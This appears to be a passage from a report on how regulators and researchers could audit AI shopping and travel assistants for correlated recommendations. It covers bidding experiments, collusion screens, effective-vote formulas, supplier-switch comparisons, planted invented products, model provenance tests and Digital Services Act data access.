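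The link is real on average but very weak. If the unexplained parts of the bids followed bell curves, two agents on the same model would bid on the same side of the prediction in about 52% of rounds. The average correlation for individual developers ranged from −0.05 to 0.17. Over 200 rounds, chance alone commonly produces correlations of 0.07 in either direction, so an outsider with only two agents' bids could not have told whether they shared a model.

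The researchers varied the models' temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. The next table gives the results for agents on the same model under the strictest auditor.

| Temperature | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.070 | −0.025 to 0.154 |
| 0.3 | 0.053 | 0.030 to 0.078 |
| 0.6 | 0.009 | −0.025 to 0.031 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to 0.014 |
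| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to 0.015 |

The interval excludes zero at only one of the five settings, 0.3, so the headline figure of 0.053 depends on that setting alone. The downward trend is better supported, because a decline this consistent across developers would occur by chance about two times in a thousand.

Randomness makes the assistants' answers less correlated. In the lock example, if the variance of each assistant's noise doubles from 0.64 to 1.28 while the common signal stays the same, the correlation falls from 0.36 to 0.22 (0.36 / 1.64). Xu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a higher temperature. That would make assistants' advice less alike by making it more erratic, and it would obscure an agreed plan just as much as a supplier's influence.

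Xu and colleagues contrast the near-zero correlation between different models with Spiro's figures of almost 0.8 for forecasts. They argue that good forecasters approach the same truth, whereas a bid has no right answer. That may explain part of the difference, but Spiro's method also inflated the correlations. Recommendations probably fall between bids and forecasts, because some locks are better than others.

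### Ordinary bidders who already move together

At the strictest auditor's 0.053, about 1,400 rounds would be enough to distinguish a single pair's link from chance, so the obvious remedy for a weak link is more data. Xu and colleagues checked whether more data would help in a real market, Ethereum's block auctions.

Ethereum is a public blockchain that adds a batch of transactions, called a block, about every 12 seconds. Specialist firms called builders assemble the blocks and bid to have theirs chosen. Their bids can move together for ordinary reasons, as Wu, Thiery and colleagues explain in *Strategic Bidding Wars in On-chain Auctions* (2023). All builders see the same public transactions, and traders often send the same private ones to several builders. Some builders also watch the highest bid and try to go just above it. Builders in these auctions therefore respond to a common signal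 and also influence one another.

Competition authorities use statistical tests called screens to decide which firms to investigate. The OECD (2022) describes the standard correlation screen, which assumes that if firms bid competitively, their bids should be uncorrelated once the analyst has allowed for information that affects those bids. The OECD warns that the results are often consistent with either an agreement or independent action.

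Xu and colleagues applied this kind of screen to 24 days of Ethereum auctions, with 77,684 bids from 39 builders. To hold false alarms to 5%, an analyst needs a correlation threshold that only 5% of ordinary pairs exceed. That threshold was 0.81 after the researchers removed pairs of bidders that they knew belonged to one operator. It fell to 0.50 when they also removed pairs that bid at nearly the same time, on the unproven assumption that such pairs share infrastructure. A pair with the 0.36 correlation of the two assistants above would not be flagged at either threshold.

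More data did not lower the threshold. The researchers took 55 pairs that had met in at least 3,000 auctions and compared results from 100 auctions with results from 3,000. The correlation that chance alone could plausibly produce fell from 0.153 to 0.028. The level that the top 5% of real pairs exceeded barely moved, from 0.910 to 0.893. (These figures are higher than 0.81 because they include bidders with the same operator.)

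More auctions give a more precise measure of each pair's correlation, but they don't make ordinary pairs less correlated, so they don't lower the level a pair must reach to stand out. Removing the five strongest patterns that ran through all the builders' bids still left that level high, at about 0.83.

A screen for collusion would have first flagged five pairs of bidders that were innocent. Their correlations were as high as 0.992 and they almost never outbid each other, but in each pair one operator ran both identities, which is lawful.

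However, Xu and colleagues put every pair they could not link to a common operator in their "ordinary" group, and they could not confirm that all of these pairs were competing honestly. If some of those builders were colluding, the true threshold would be lower than 0.50 to 0.81.

The figures also don't transfer directly to assistants. Block builders don't run language models, and the researchers acknowledge that they link the market data to their experiment only by argument. Both halves of the study concern bids rather than recommendations, and each bid is a single number in a contest with one winner. An auditor of assistants would need a new threshold but would have little data for setting it, because five major assistants make only ten pairs, and nobody knows which of those are unconnected.

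Screens that test one firm at a time can also miss dependence between firms entirely. Comparing firms in pairs doesn't always reveal it either. In *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026), Imhof, Madies and Huber found that the standard correlation test flagged only 17 of 103 pairs of firms in a documented Swiss cartel.

### Counting independent decision-makers

Xu and colleagues conclude that regulators should stop trying to infer a conspiracy from bids and instead count the independent decision-makers in a market. They measured this with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the competitors' shares, in this case their shares of leading bids on a single day. The index is 1 when one competitor has everything. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized competitors that would produce the same index.

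| How the bidders are counted | Number of bidders | Index | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every identity separately | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| Grouped by known operator | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| Also grouped by similar bidding | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

Grouping identities by known operator raised measured concentration by about 248%, and also grouping them by similar bidding brought the increase to about 325%. A market that seemed to have 15 equal competitors had closer to four.

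Correlation is much better suited to finding builders with the same operator than to proving collusion. At a threshold of 0.80, it identified about 96% of the 24 pairs known to share one, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. But those pairs came from only six operators, and the operator records covered only half of the builders. Grouping by bidding behaviour alone was unreliable. At one setting, it merged two separate operators and split another operator's five identities.

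The same sum works for assistants. Five assistants with 20% of users each have an index of 0.20. If three of them use the same base model and are counted as one, the index rises to 0.44, equivalent to about 2.3 equal competitors. But this treats the three as identical, though they may not be.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula that allows for partial dependence. If *n* models make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth this many independent votes:

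$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of questions, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent models of the same accuracy.

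Hard questions explain some of this agreement, but probably not most. In Kohli's test, difficulty alone produced an average correlation of only 0.06. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so questions that are easy for people but hard for language models could explain part of the rest.

*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar result in a test closer to shopping, in which 21 model judges checked labels for products sold online. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so together the judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If the between-family correlation held, 21 judges from different families would still be worth only about 2.7 votes.

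Adding more models quickly stops helping, because the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/*ρ*. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), a panel of 32 models was worth about two effective votes on each of three tasks. Replacing some of the most accurate models, which made the same mistakes, with weaker ones made the panel both more accurate and more independent.

By this formula, five assistants with the 0.36 correlation from the lock example would be worth about two independent opinions. That number can help someone decide how far to trust a second opinion, whatever caused the correlation. A court would still need to know the cause, because the number is the same whether the assistants share a supplier or their vendors made a deal.

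An auditor without an answer key might apply Kohli's formula to raw agreement. If five assistants always recommended the same lock, the auditor would then count them as one opinion, even if each had independently found the best lock.

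## Audit designs that separate shared suppliers from coordination

To find out why assistants agree, an auditor has to change something, or wait for something to change, and see which assistants' recommendations change in response. Suppose assistants A and B both push users towards the same hotels. The table lists what should happen if A gets a new supplier with a different ranking, if A's vendor stops earning commission from those hotels, or if A alone stops recommending them.

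| Why A and B agree | A changes supplier | A's vendor loses its commission | A alone stops recommending the hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both respond to the same facts | A carries on | A carries on | B does not react |
| Both use one supplier's ranking | A stops, B carries on | Both carry on | B does not react |
| Each vendor separately seeks commission | A carries on | A stops, B carries on | B does not react |
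| The vendors coordinate directly | A carries on | A stops, then B reacts | B reacts |
| The vendors coordinate through the supplier | A stops, then B may react | A stops, then B reacts | B reacts |

B's reaction in the last column is the clearest sign of coordination, but an outsider can seldom get one vendor to change its answers. The first column is easy to misread because A will stop steering when it leaves the supplier, whether the supplier only sells both vendors the same ranking or also passes messages between them. The auditor therefore has to keep watching B. Real cases can also combine several rows, since two vendors may share a supplier, want commission and coordinate.

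### When an assistant changes supplier

Vendors sometimes change suppliers for their own reasons, and an auditor can treat the change as an experiment. The auditor compares how the assistant's answers changed after the switch with how answers changed over the same period in an assistant that did not switch. The second assistant helps show which changes would have happened anyway, for instance because a new product came out that month.

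Say an assistant names a certain bicycle lock in 40% of its answers while it buys rankings from one supplier, and in 22% after it moves to another. Over the same weeks, the comparison assistant goes from 10% to 12%. The estimated effect of the switch is:

$$(22-40)-(12-10) = -20 \text{ percentage points}$$

With 500 independent answers in each of the four groups, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −27 to −13. Repeated answers to the same question are not independent, so the real interval would be wider.

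The calculation assumes that the first assistant would also have gained 2 points without the switch. If it had instead grown by the same proportion as the comparison assistant, it would have reached 48%, and the effect would be −26 points. Using a comparison assistant that starts from a similar level avoids most of this uncertainty.

This design requires dated answers from before the switch. Vendors may give no notice, so auditors should start saving answers long before they suspect anything.

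The main danger is that the vendor changes something else at the same time. If it releases a new model in the week it changes search supplier, the 20-point fall will include the effects of both. Imhof and colleagues faced a similar problem when they compared prices before and after their Swiss road-building cartel collapsed in 2005. To check their method, they pretended that something had changed in 2002, in the middle of the cartel, and correctly found no significant effect. An auditor can run the same placebo test with a false switching date, but it will not reveal a second change on the true date.

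A 20-point fall is evidence that the supplier influenced one assistant, but it does not explain why two assistants agreed. To explain that, the auditor also needs a rival assistant that stayed with the old supplier. If the two assistants ranked the same lock first for 60% of requests before the switch and 45% afterwards, the shared supplier probably accounted for about 15 points of their agreement. Any agreement still above the baseline needs another explanation.

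Few cases of an assistant switching suppliers have been studied well. The Gemini 2.5 Flash update changed a shopping agent's choices, but the new version came from the same supplier. Cursor could provide a better case if it drops its Chinese base model, because coding assistants that keep that model could serve as the comparison.

Auditors could also use the spread of advertising. OpenAI extended ads in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. They cite an estimate that ads appear in 10% to 14% of sessions with product questions. Anyone who saved ChatGPT's answers from July could compare how answers changed in those markets with how they changed in countries where advertising stayed the same.

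The effect might be hard to detect. If ads appeared in 12% of sessions and made ChatGPT 10 percentage points more likely to recommend the advertised product in those sessions, the average recommendation rate across all sessions would rise by only 1.2 points. An auditor would need around 45,000 answers in each of the four groups to detect that rise reliably for a product that ChatGPT names about 30% of the time.

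### Swapping one input at a time

An auditor can change an assistant's inputs by asking the same questions with web search on and off, with and without a user's history, or with and without ads. If two assistants agree much less when both have search switched off, their search results probably contributed to the agreement.

The auditor can also run two vendors' instructions on the same base model. Suppose model 1 names a lock in 60% of answers with vendor A's instructions and 56% with vendor B's, while model 2 names it in 24% and 20%. Changing the model shifts the rate by 36 points and changing the instructions shifts it by only 4, so the model is the better place to look for the cause. In the bidding experiment by Xu and colleagues, agents built on one model remained slightly correlated under different instructions, while agents on different models did not.

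Search results can change during the day, so the auditor should send the requests for each comparison close together and shuffle the order of the questions before each round, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did.

Outsiders can do some of this through developer access, which lets them turn search off and write their own instructions. The results may not hold for the consumer product, though. Outsiders need a vendor's help to test its confidential instructions or to remove data it bought from a broker. The effect of ads is also hard to isolate, because an ad-free ChatGPT account may differ in other ways, such as the model it uses.

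Swapping one input at a time can mislead when either of two inputs is enough to produce the same recommendation. For example, an assistant might name a lock if either its training or its search results favour it. If both do, turning off search changes nothing, and neither does replacing the model while search stays on. An auditor who tried only these two swaps would wrongly conclude that neither input mattered, when together they explain the whole preference. Monaco and colleagues' results suggest this could happen in practice, because GPT often put famous travel brands into its first search queries. With three inputs, a careful auditor would test all eight combinations of on and off.

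### Planting an invented product

Tracing can reveal which assistants have access to the same source. It works like a dye that engineers put into a river to find out where the water goes:

1. The auditor invents a bicycle lock with a name that appears nowhere on the web.
2. One supplier adds it to its product feed. Other suppliers receive locks with different invented names, so that each name identifies one feed.
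3. The auditor asks every assistant for lock recommendations, then asks about each invented lock by name.
4. The suppliers remove the listings.

If two assistants can both describe a lock listed in only one feed, they probably both use that feed or something that copies it. An answer within days of the listing suggests that the information came from search or product data, since training a new model usually takes much longer.

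The suppliers must agree to take part, unless the auditor uses a public web page. The listing should say that the lock is out of stock so that nobody tries to order one. An auditor should never invent a medicine or a safety device.

Google used a version of this method against Microsoft in 2011. It attached unrelated pages to about 100 nonsense searches, and a few of those results later appeared on Microsoft's Bing. Microsoft replied that Bing learned from what people clicked on while using its browser software. The test found a real connection between the two search engines, but could not show whether that connection counted as copying.

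A planted name can also leak. Once somebody mentions the lock on a forum, any assistant with web search may find it, so only the first few days of results are easy to interpret. An answer that doesn't mention the lock is weak evidence that the assistant never retrieved it, because assistants leave out most of what they retrieve. By recording their browser's network traffic as well as the visible answers, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues captured search activity and the data behind ChatGPT's product displays. Such a recording might contain the invented lock even when the answer does not.

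A successful trace shows only that an assistant had access to a feed. The auditor still needs a swap or a supplier change to find out how much the feed affected the assistant's recommendations.

### Testing whether two models have a common origin

When a vendor does not disclose its base model, an auditor can check whether the vendor's model gives answers similar to those of a suspected parent. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the model being tested many varied prompts and count how often its output matches the suspected parent's. Unrelated models sometimes match by coincidence, so the researchers also compare the tested model with several control models. They infer a link only if it matches the suspected parent significantly more often than it matches any control.

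Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use the parent's peculiar mistakes instead:

1. They give the parent 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with the options in every rotated order.
2. They look for questions on which it confidently chooses the same wrong answer whatever the order, and on which an unrelated model tends to choose something else.
3. They keep the best 40 and put them to the suspect, again in every rotated order. With four options per question, this makes 160 answers.
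4. They calculate the share of answers that match the parent's.

In one example, a model adapted from the parent matched the parent's answer on 39 of 40 selected questions, compared with 10 of 40 for an unrelated model. With randomly chosen questions, the gap was much smaller, 32 to 21.

Across 770 pairs of models, the test identified 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of unrelated ones. The best older method identified 19.4% under the same conditions, partly because many of the comparisons used different prompt formats for the parent and the suspect. When both received plain prompts, the rates were closer, at 89.8% and 81.6%. The test also remained effective when the researchers added new instructions or retrieved documents to the suspect's input, as a vendor might.

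Even a 1% false-alarm rate can make a sizable share of accusations false if few products are related. Suppose an auditor tests 200 pairs and 10 have a common origin. The test would correctly flag about nine pairs and wrongly flag about two, so roughly one accusation in six would be false. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the test as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

The models in the study were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and none was set up to evade the test. The auditor needs the parent model's probabilities for each answer to choose the questions. These are easy to get from an open-weight model but may require the developer's help for a closed one. The auditor needs only text answers from the suspect model.

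Assistants can give similar answers without sharing a base model. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. Inferring a shared base model from similar answers is the most important mistake for an audit of correlated steering to avoid, because shared data and a shared base model call for different remedies.

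One test uses the order of a model's training examples. A model tends to retain recent examples better, so it gives them slightly higher probabilities. The model's developer takes a sample of its training texts, measures the probability that the suspect model gives each one, and checks whether texts from later in training score higher. If the developer shuffled the texts at random, an independent model's probabilities can track that order only by chance, even if it trained on the same texts. This lets the developer calculate the exact probability of a false alarm.

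Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 models adapted from the Pythia and OLMo research families. In all but six cases, the chance of getting such a strong result from an unrelated model was about one in 100 million or less. However, the method requires the training order, which normally only the developer has. A regulator might obtain it, but a university team usually could not.

None of these tests would detect that two unrelated models use the same search index or advertising marketplace.

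### What a file compressor can reveal

The compression method that Tieman and Markou used to predict shared mistakes looks like another origin test, but it answers a different question. It begins with the distance between two answers:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

*C(x)* and *C(y)* are the compressed sizes of the two answers, and *C(xy)* is their compressed size when combined into one file. If the answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 650 bytes together, the distance is (650 − 400) / 500 = 0.5. Nearly identical answers would have a distance close to 0.

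Two answers can get a low distance just because they use the same characters equally often. The researchers therefore scrambled each answer 20 times, measured the distances again, and used only the part of the original distance that the scrambled versions did not predict. Models that seemed more different made slightly more of the same mistakes before this correction, but fewer after it.

The researchers applied the method to about 190,000 answers, with 38 models each answering 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. After they controlled for ability and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between corrected distance and shared mistakes was −0.216 (95% confidence interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative, as expected, on all ten sets of test questions, but statistically distinguishable from zero on only four.

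A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the rankings, far too little to identify a supplier. Tieman and Markou call what they measure "inferred generative-process diversity" and note that it can reflect a model's weights, later training, instructions or settings. They have not yet tested it on assistants with memory and search tools. An auditor could use the distances to decide which pairs of products to test first for a common origin.

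### Watching for a response to a rival

To test for coordination, an auditor needs an event that changes one vendor's answers but cannot affect its rival's through a shared supplier. For example, if a court orders vendor A to stop recommending a hotel chain in 50 of 100 similar cities, the auditor can check whether rival vendor B's recommendations change more in those 50 cities than in the others.

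If A names the chain 20 points less often in the affected cities, and B's share falls 3 points more there than elsewhere, B has moved about 15% as far as A. A vendor could create better evidence by choosing the cities at random, but one that is part of a secret deal has little reason to help unless it has confessed in return for leniency.

Throughout the test, the auditor must check that neither B's suppliers nor what they supply has changed, because the same search engine can return different pages from one week to the next. If travel sites report the court order and B reads them, B will respond to the news without monitoring A. A's answers can also reach B through forums where users post them.

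B's vendor may need hundreds of answers to notice that A has changed, so a month without a reaction from B doesn't rule out a deal. A reaction isn't necessarily unlawful either, because companies are generally allowed to watch their rivals and adapt on their own.

The auditor can therefore add a test of motive, by asking whether the steering would pay if the rival did not join in. Imagine that a vendor earns an average of $20 on each of 100 bookings, or $2,000. If it recommends only high-commission hotels, it earns $25 per booking but loses some customers:

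| | Bookings | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Neither vendor restricts its recommendations | 100 | $2,000 |
| This vendor restricts them alone | 70 | $1,750 |
| Both vendors restrict them | 90 | $2,250 |

Here the vendor loses $250 by favouring the hotels alone and gains $250 if its rival does the same, so favouring them makes little business sense unless it expects the rival to do so too. If it kept 90 bookings when acting alone, it would have an ordinary reason to favour those hotels. Assistants seem quite likely to keep that many, because users may not notice worse advice. The test requires confidential data on bookings and commissions, and a vendor that misjudged its customers could fail it without coordinating with anyone.

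*Missing Bids*, a study of Japanese public contracts, applies similar reasoning to auctions. It finds that very few losing bids were just above the winning bid. A company that usually wins by a clear margin could raise its bid slightly with little risk of losing, so it is odd that companies competing for profit did not.

### Adapting tests for bid rigging

Economists have standard tests for whether companies that bid for contracts are really competing. Bajari and Ye used two of them in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (2003) to study road-repair contracts from 1994 to 1998 in Minnesota and the Dakotas.

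They first predicted each bid from things that affect costs and competition, such as the company's distance from the site, how busy it was, and how close its nearest rival was. The tests then look for two signs of competition:

- *Conditional independence* means that, once the analyst has allowed for these factors, one company's unusually high or low bids are unrelated to another's.
- *Exchangeability* means that costs alone determine how companies bid. Two companies in the same position should respond to distance in the same way, and neither should go easier on a particular rival.

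For the first test, they took the correlation *r* between the unexplained parts of two companies' bids in *n* common auctions and calculated:

$$z = \frac{\sqrt{n-3}}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

If the companies bid independently, *z* should fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. One pair met in 67 auctions and had a correlation of −0.52, which gives *z* = −4.66. We would expect a negative correlation if companies take turns, with one deliberately bidding high whenever the other wants to win.

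Four of the 23 pairs failed this test and one other pair failed the exchangeability test, but only two of these five pairs regularly bid against each other. Both included the largest company, whose owner had gone to prison for bid rigging in the 1980s. Bajari and Ye still did not conclude that the companies were colluding. They estimated the profit margins under competition and under collusion, and the margins under competition were far closer to what two industry experts expected.

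The economists' main warning is that if two companies always use a quote from the same subcontractor, their bids will move together even if they aren't colluding. A shared search engine or hotel-ranking service could likewise make assistants' recommendations move together. In an early version of the analysis, many pairs of companies failed the tests. Contractors suggested that the economists had overlooked companies' familiarity with state regulations, and adding it helped to explain the pattern. An auditor of travel assistants should show any unexplained agreement to people in the hotel trade before accusing anyone of coordination.

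To use these tests on recommendations, an auditor would have to make several changes:

1. The outcome is whether an assistant names a hotel, not a price. The auditor predicts the chance of this from the hotel's fit with the request, its price, its reviews and the commission it pays to each vendor.
2. The supplier's ranking must be among the predictors, for the same reason as the subcontractor's quote.
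3. The threshold for suspicion should come from pairs of assistants with no known link, because ordinary competitors' choices can be strongly correlated.
4. Honest vendors may weigh price and reviews differently, so the auditor should not expect them to be exchangeable. It is more useful to check whether one vendor gives commission more weight in cities where a particular rival operates, when everything else is equal.

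The factors must also vary. If every hotel paid the same commission to every vendor all year, the auditor could not learn how the vendors respond to commission. Bajari and Ye prove a similar result for auctions. Without variation in costs, the bids of a cartel that excludes some companies can look exactly like competitive bids.

A cartel can pass both tests even when costs vary. If every company works out its competitive bid and adds 10%, the pattern of bids still looks competitive. In 2003, the economists knew of no real cartel that had deliberately passed both tests, but Imhof and colleagues have since documented how a real one could avoid detection. Under the Swiss cartel's written rules, contracts went to companies that were nearby or had spare capacity, much as they would have under competition, and 42% of pairs passed both tests.

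The exchangeability test did especially badly. It flagged 33% of pairs during the cartel and 54% of the pairs it could examine afterwards, when the companies were supposedly competing. The later sample was small, but a test that may flag more pairs after a cartel ends is a poor basis for an accusation. Travel vendors could escape detection in much the same way if they agreed to favour high-commission hotels only among those that suit the user.

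### What company records can settle

Records can answer questions that experiments leave open, above all why a vendor made a change. Four kinds would be most useful:

- **Supplier lists with dates and model versions** reveal which products used the same input at the same time. They also supply the switching dates that a before-and-after comparison needs.
- **Contracts** may state whether a supplier can use one client's confidential data to serve another, or whether its terms depend on rivals signing up too.
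- **System logs** record what an assistant received before it answered. If the supplier had already removed the low-commission hotels, the vendors may not have known about it.
- **Messages and meeting notes** can show whether a vendor expected its rivals to follow. They matter most when a common supplier may have passed information between them, since a court would look for an understanding among the vendors.

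Competition authorities can demand documents and search offices, while researchers usually depend on what companies publish. Records also have gaps, because companies delete logs and using an open-weight model may leave no invoice or contract. A vendor may also not know where its supplier gets data, so the auditor may have to question the supplier's own suppliers.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

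European auditors are about to get more access to ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT was now a "very large online search engine". The Act puts extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

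The designation opens several routes, which Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe:

| Who gets access | What they can get |
|---|---|
| Independent auditors | OpenAI must undergo an audit at least once a year |
| The Commission and national authorities | Data from OpenAI |
| Vetted researchers | Data for research on systemic risks, or on whether OpenAI's measures against them work |
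| Other researchers, including those at non-profits | Data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface |
| Everyone | A searchable archive of ads |

Auditors could use the ad archive straight away to investigate correlated steering. The law requires it to list the advertiser and whoever paid for each ad, so an auditor could look for brands that appear in both ChatGPT's archive and Google's. Vetted researchers could also request search logs or the dates of supplier changes, if they can connect the request to a systemic risk. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is already using this kind of access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

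Some investigations fit the systemic-risk requirement better than others. A study of election advice fits well because the Commission lists electoral processes among the risks that OpenAI must assess. A study of hotel commissions would have to rely on consumer protection, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also count among the risks the law covers.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Many conversations involve no web search, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled. If it doesn't count, researchers could get data on search results and still learn little about preferences that come from the base model.

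The law also applies to each service separately. An auditor who checks OpenAI's compliance has no duty to compare ChatGPT with its rivals, and the designation gives no access to the records of a company that only supplies OpenAI. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe the Google and OpenAI products they tested as the only AI assistants with this designation. Researchers who want to compare ChatGPT with Claude or Perplexity would therefore need those vendors' cooperation or another legal power.

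### An audit plan

A regulator that notices two travel assistants repeatedly recommending the same high-commission hotels could work through the following steps, starting with those that are inexpensive and require no accusation. If it already has a tip-off about a secret deal, it should go straight to the last step, because asking the companies to cooperate first would give them time to destroy evidence.

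1. **Fix the comparison before collecting answers.** The regulator chooses the questions, the baseline and a varied comparison group, including a hotel-ranking method that uses no language model. As the work of Jo and colleagues showed, these choices can decide how much excess agreement it finds. Human travel agents could provide another baseline, though the regulator would have to decide which agents to ask.

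2. **Measure the agreement.** It puts each question to the consumer products several times, to allow for each assistant's own variation. If it finds no excess agreement, it has no case for correlated steering on that baseline, though vendors that divide the market between them could also produce this result. If the assistants agree too often and favour hotels that suit users poorly, the regulator can report correlated steering and warn users that a second opinion is worth less than it seems. It cannot yet name a cause.

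3. **Look for common suppliers.** It asks the vendors for dated supplier lists and checks them with origin tests and invented hotels that nobody can book. A positive result would justify a request for contracts and logs. It would not justify a penalty, since vendors may lawfully use the same supplier.

4. **Change the inputs.** It swaps search, personal data, ads and base models, separately and together, and studies any past change of supplier. If agreement falls sharply when one supplier's ranking disappears, the regulator has good grounds to ask for a correction to that ranking or for a second source. If agreement persists, it should check whether the remaining inputs or a common interest in commission can explain it.

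5. **Test for a response.** With the suppliers held fixed, it looks for an event that changed only one vendor's answers or commission. If the rival reacts, and the steering would lose money without the rival's participation, a formal competition investigation is justified. If the rival does not react, the regulator should put more effort into suppliers and incentives, while remembering that vendors can be slow to notice a change.

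6. **Use legal powers to obtain communications.** The regulator examines messages between the vendors and through any common supplier, along with the reasons each vendor recorded for its changes. Evidence that they agreed to favour the same hotels, or knowingly joined a common plan, could justify an infringement case. If the records show only that both bought the same ranking, the regulator should close the cartel case and deal with the ranking itself.
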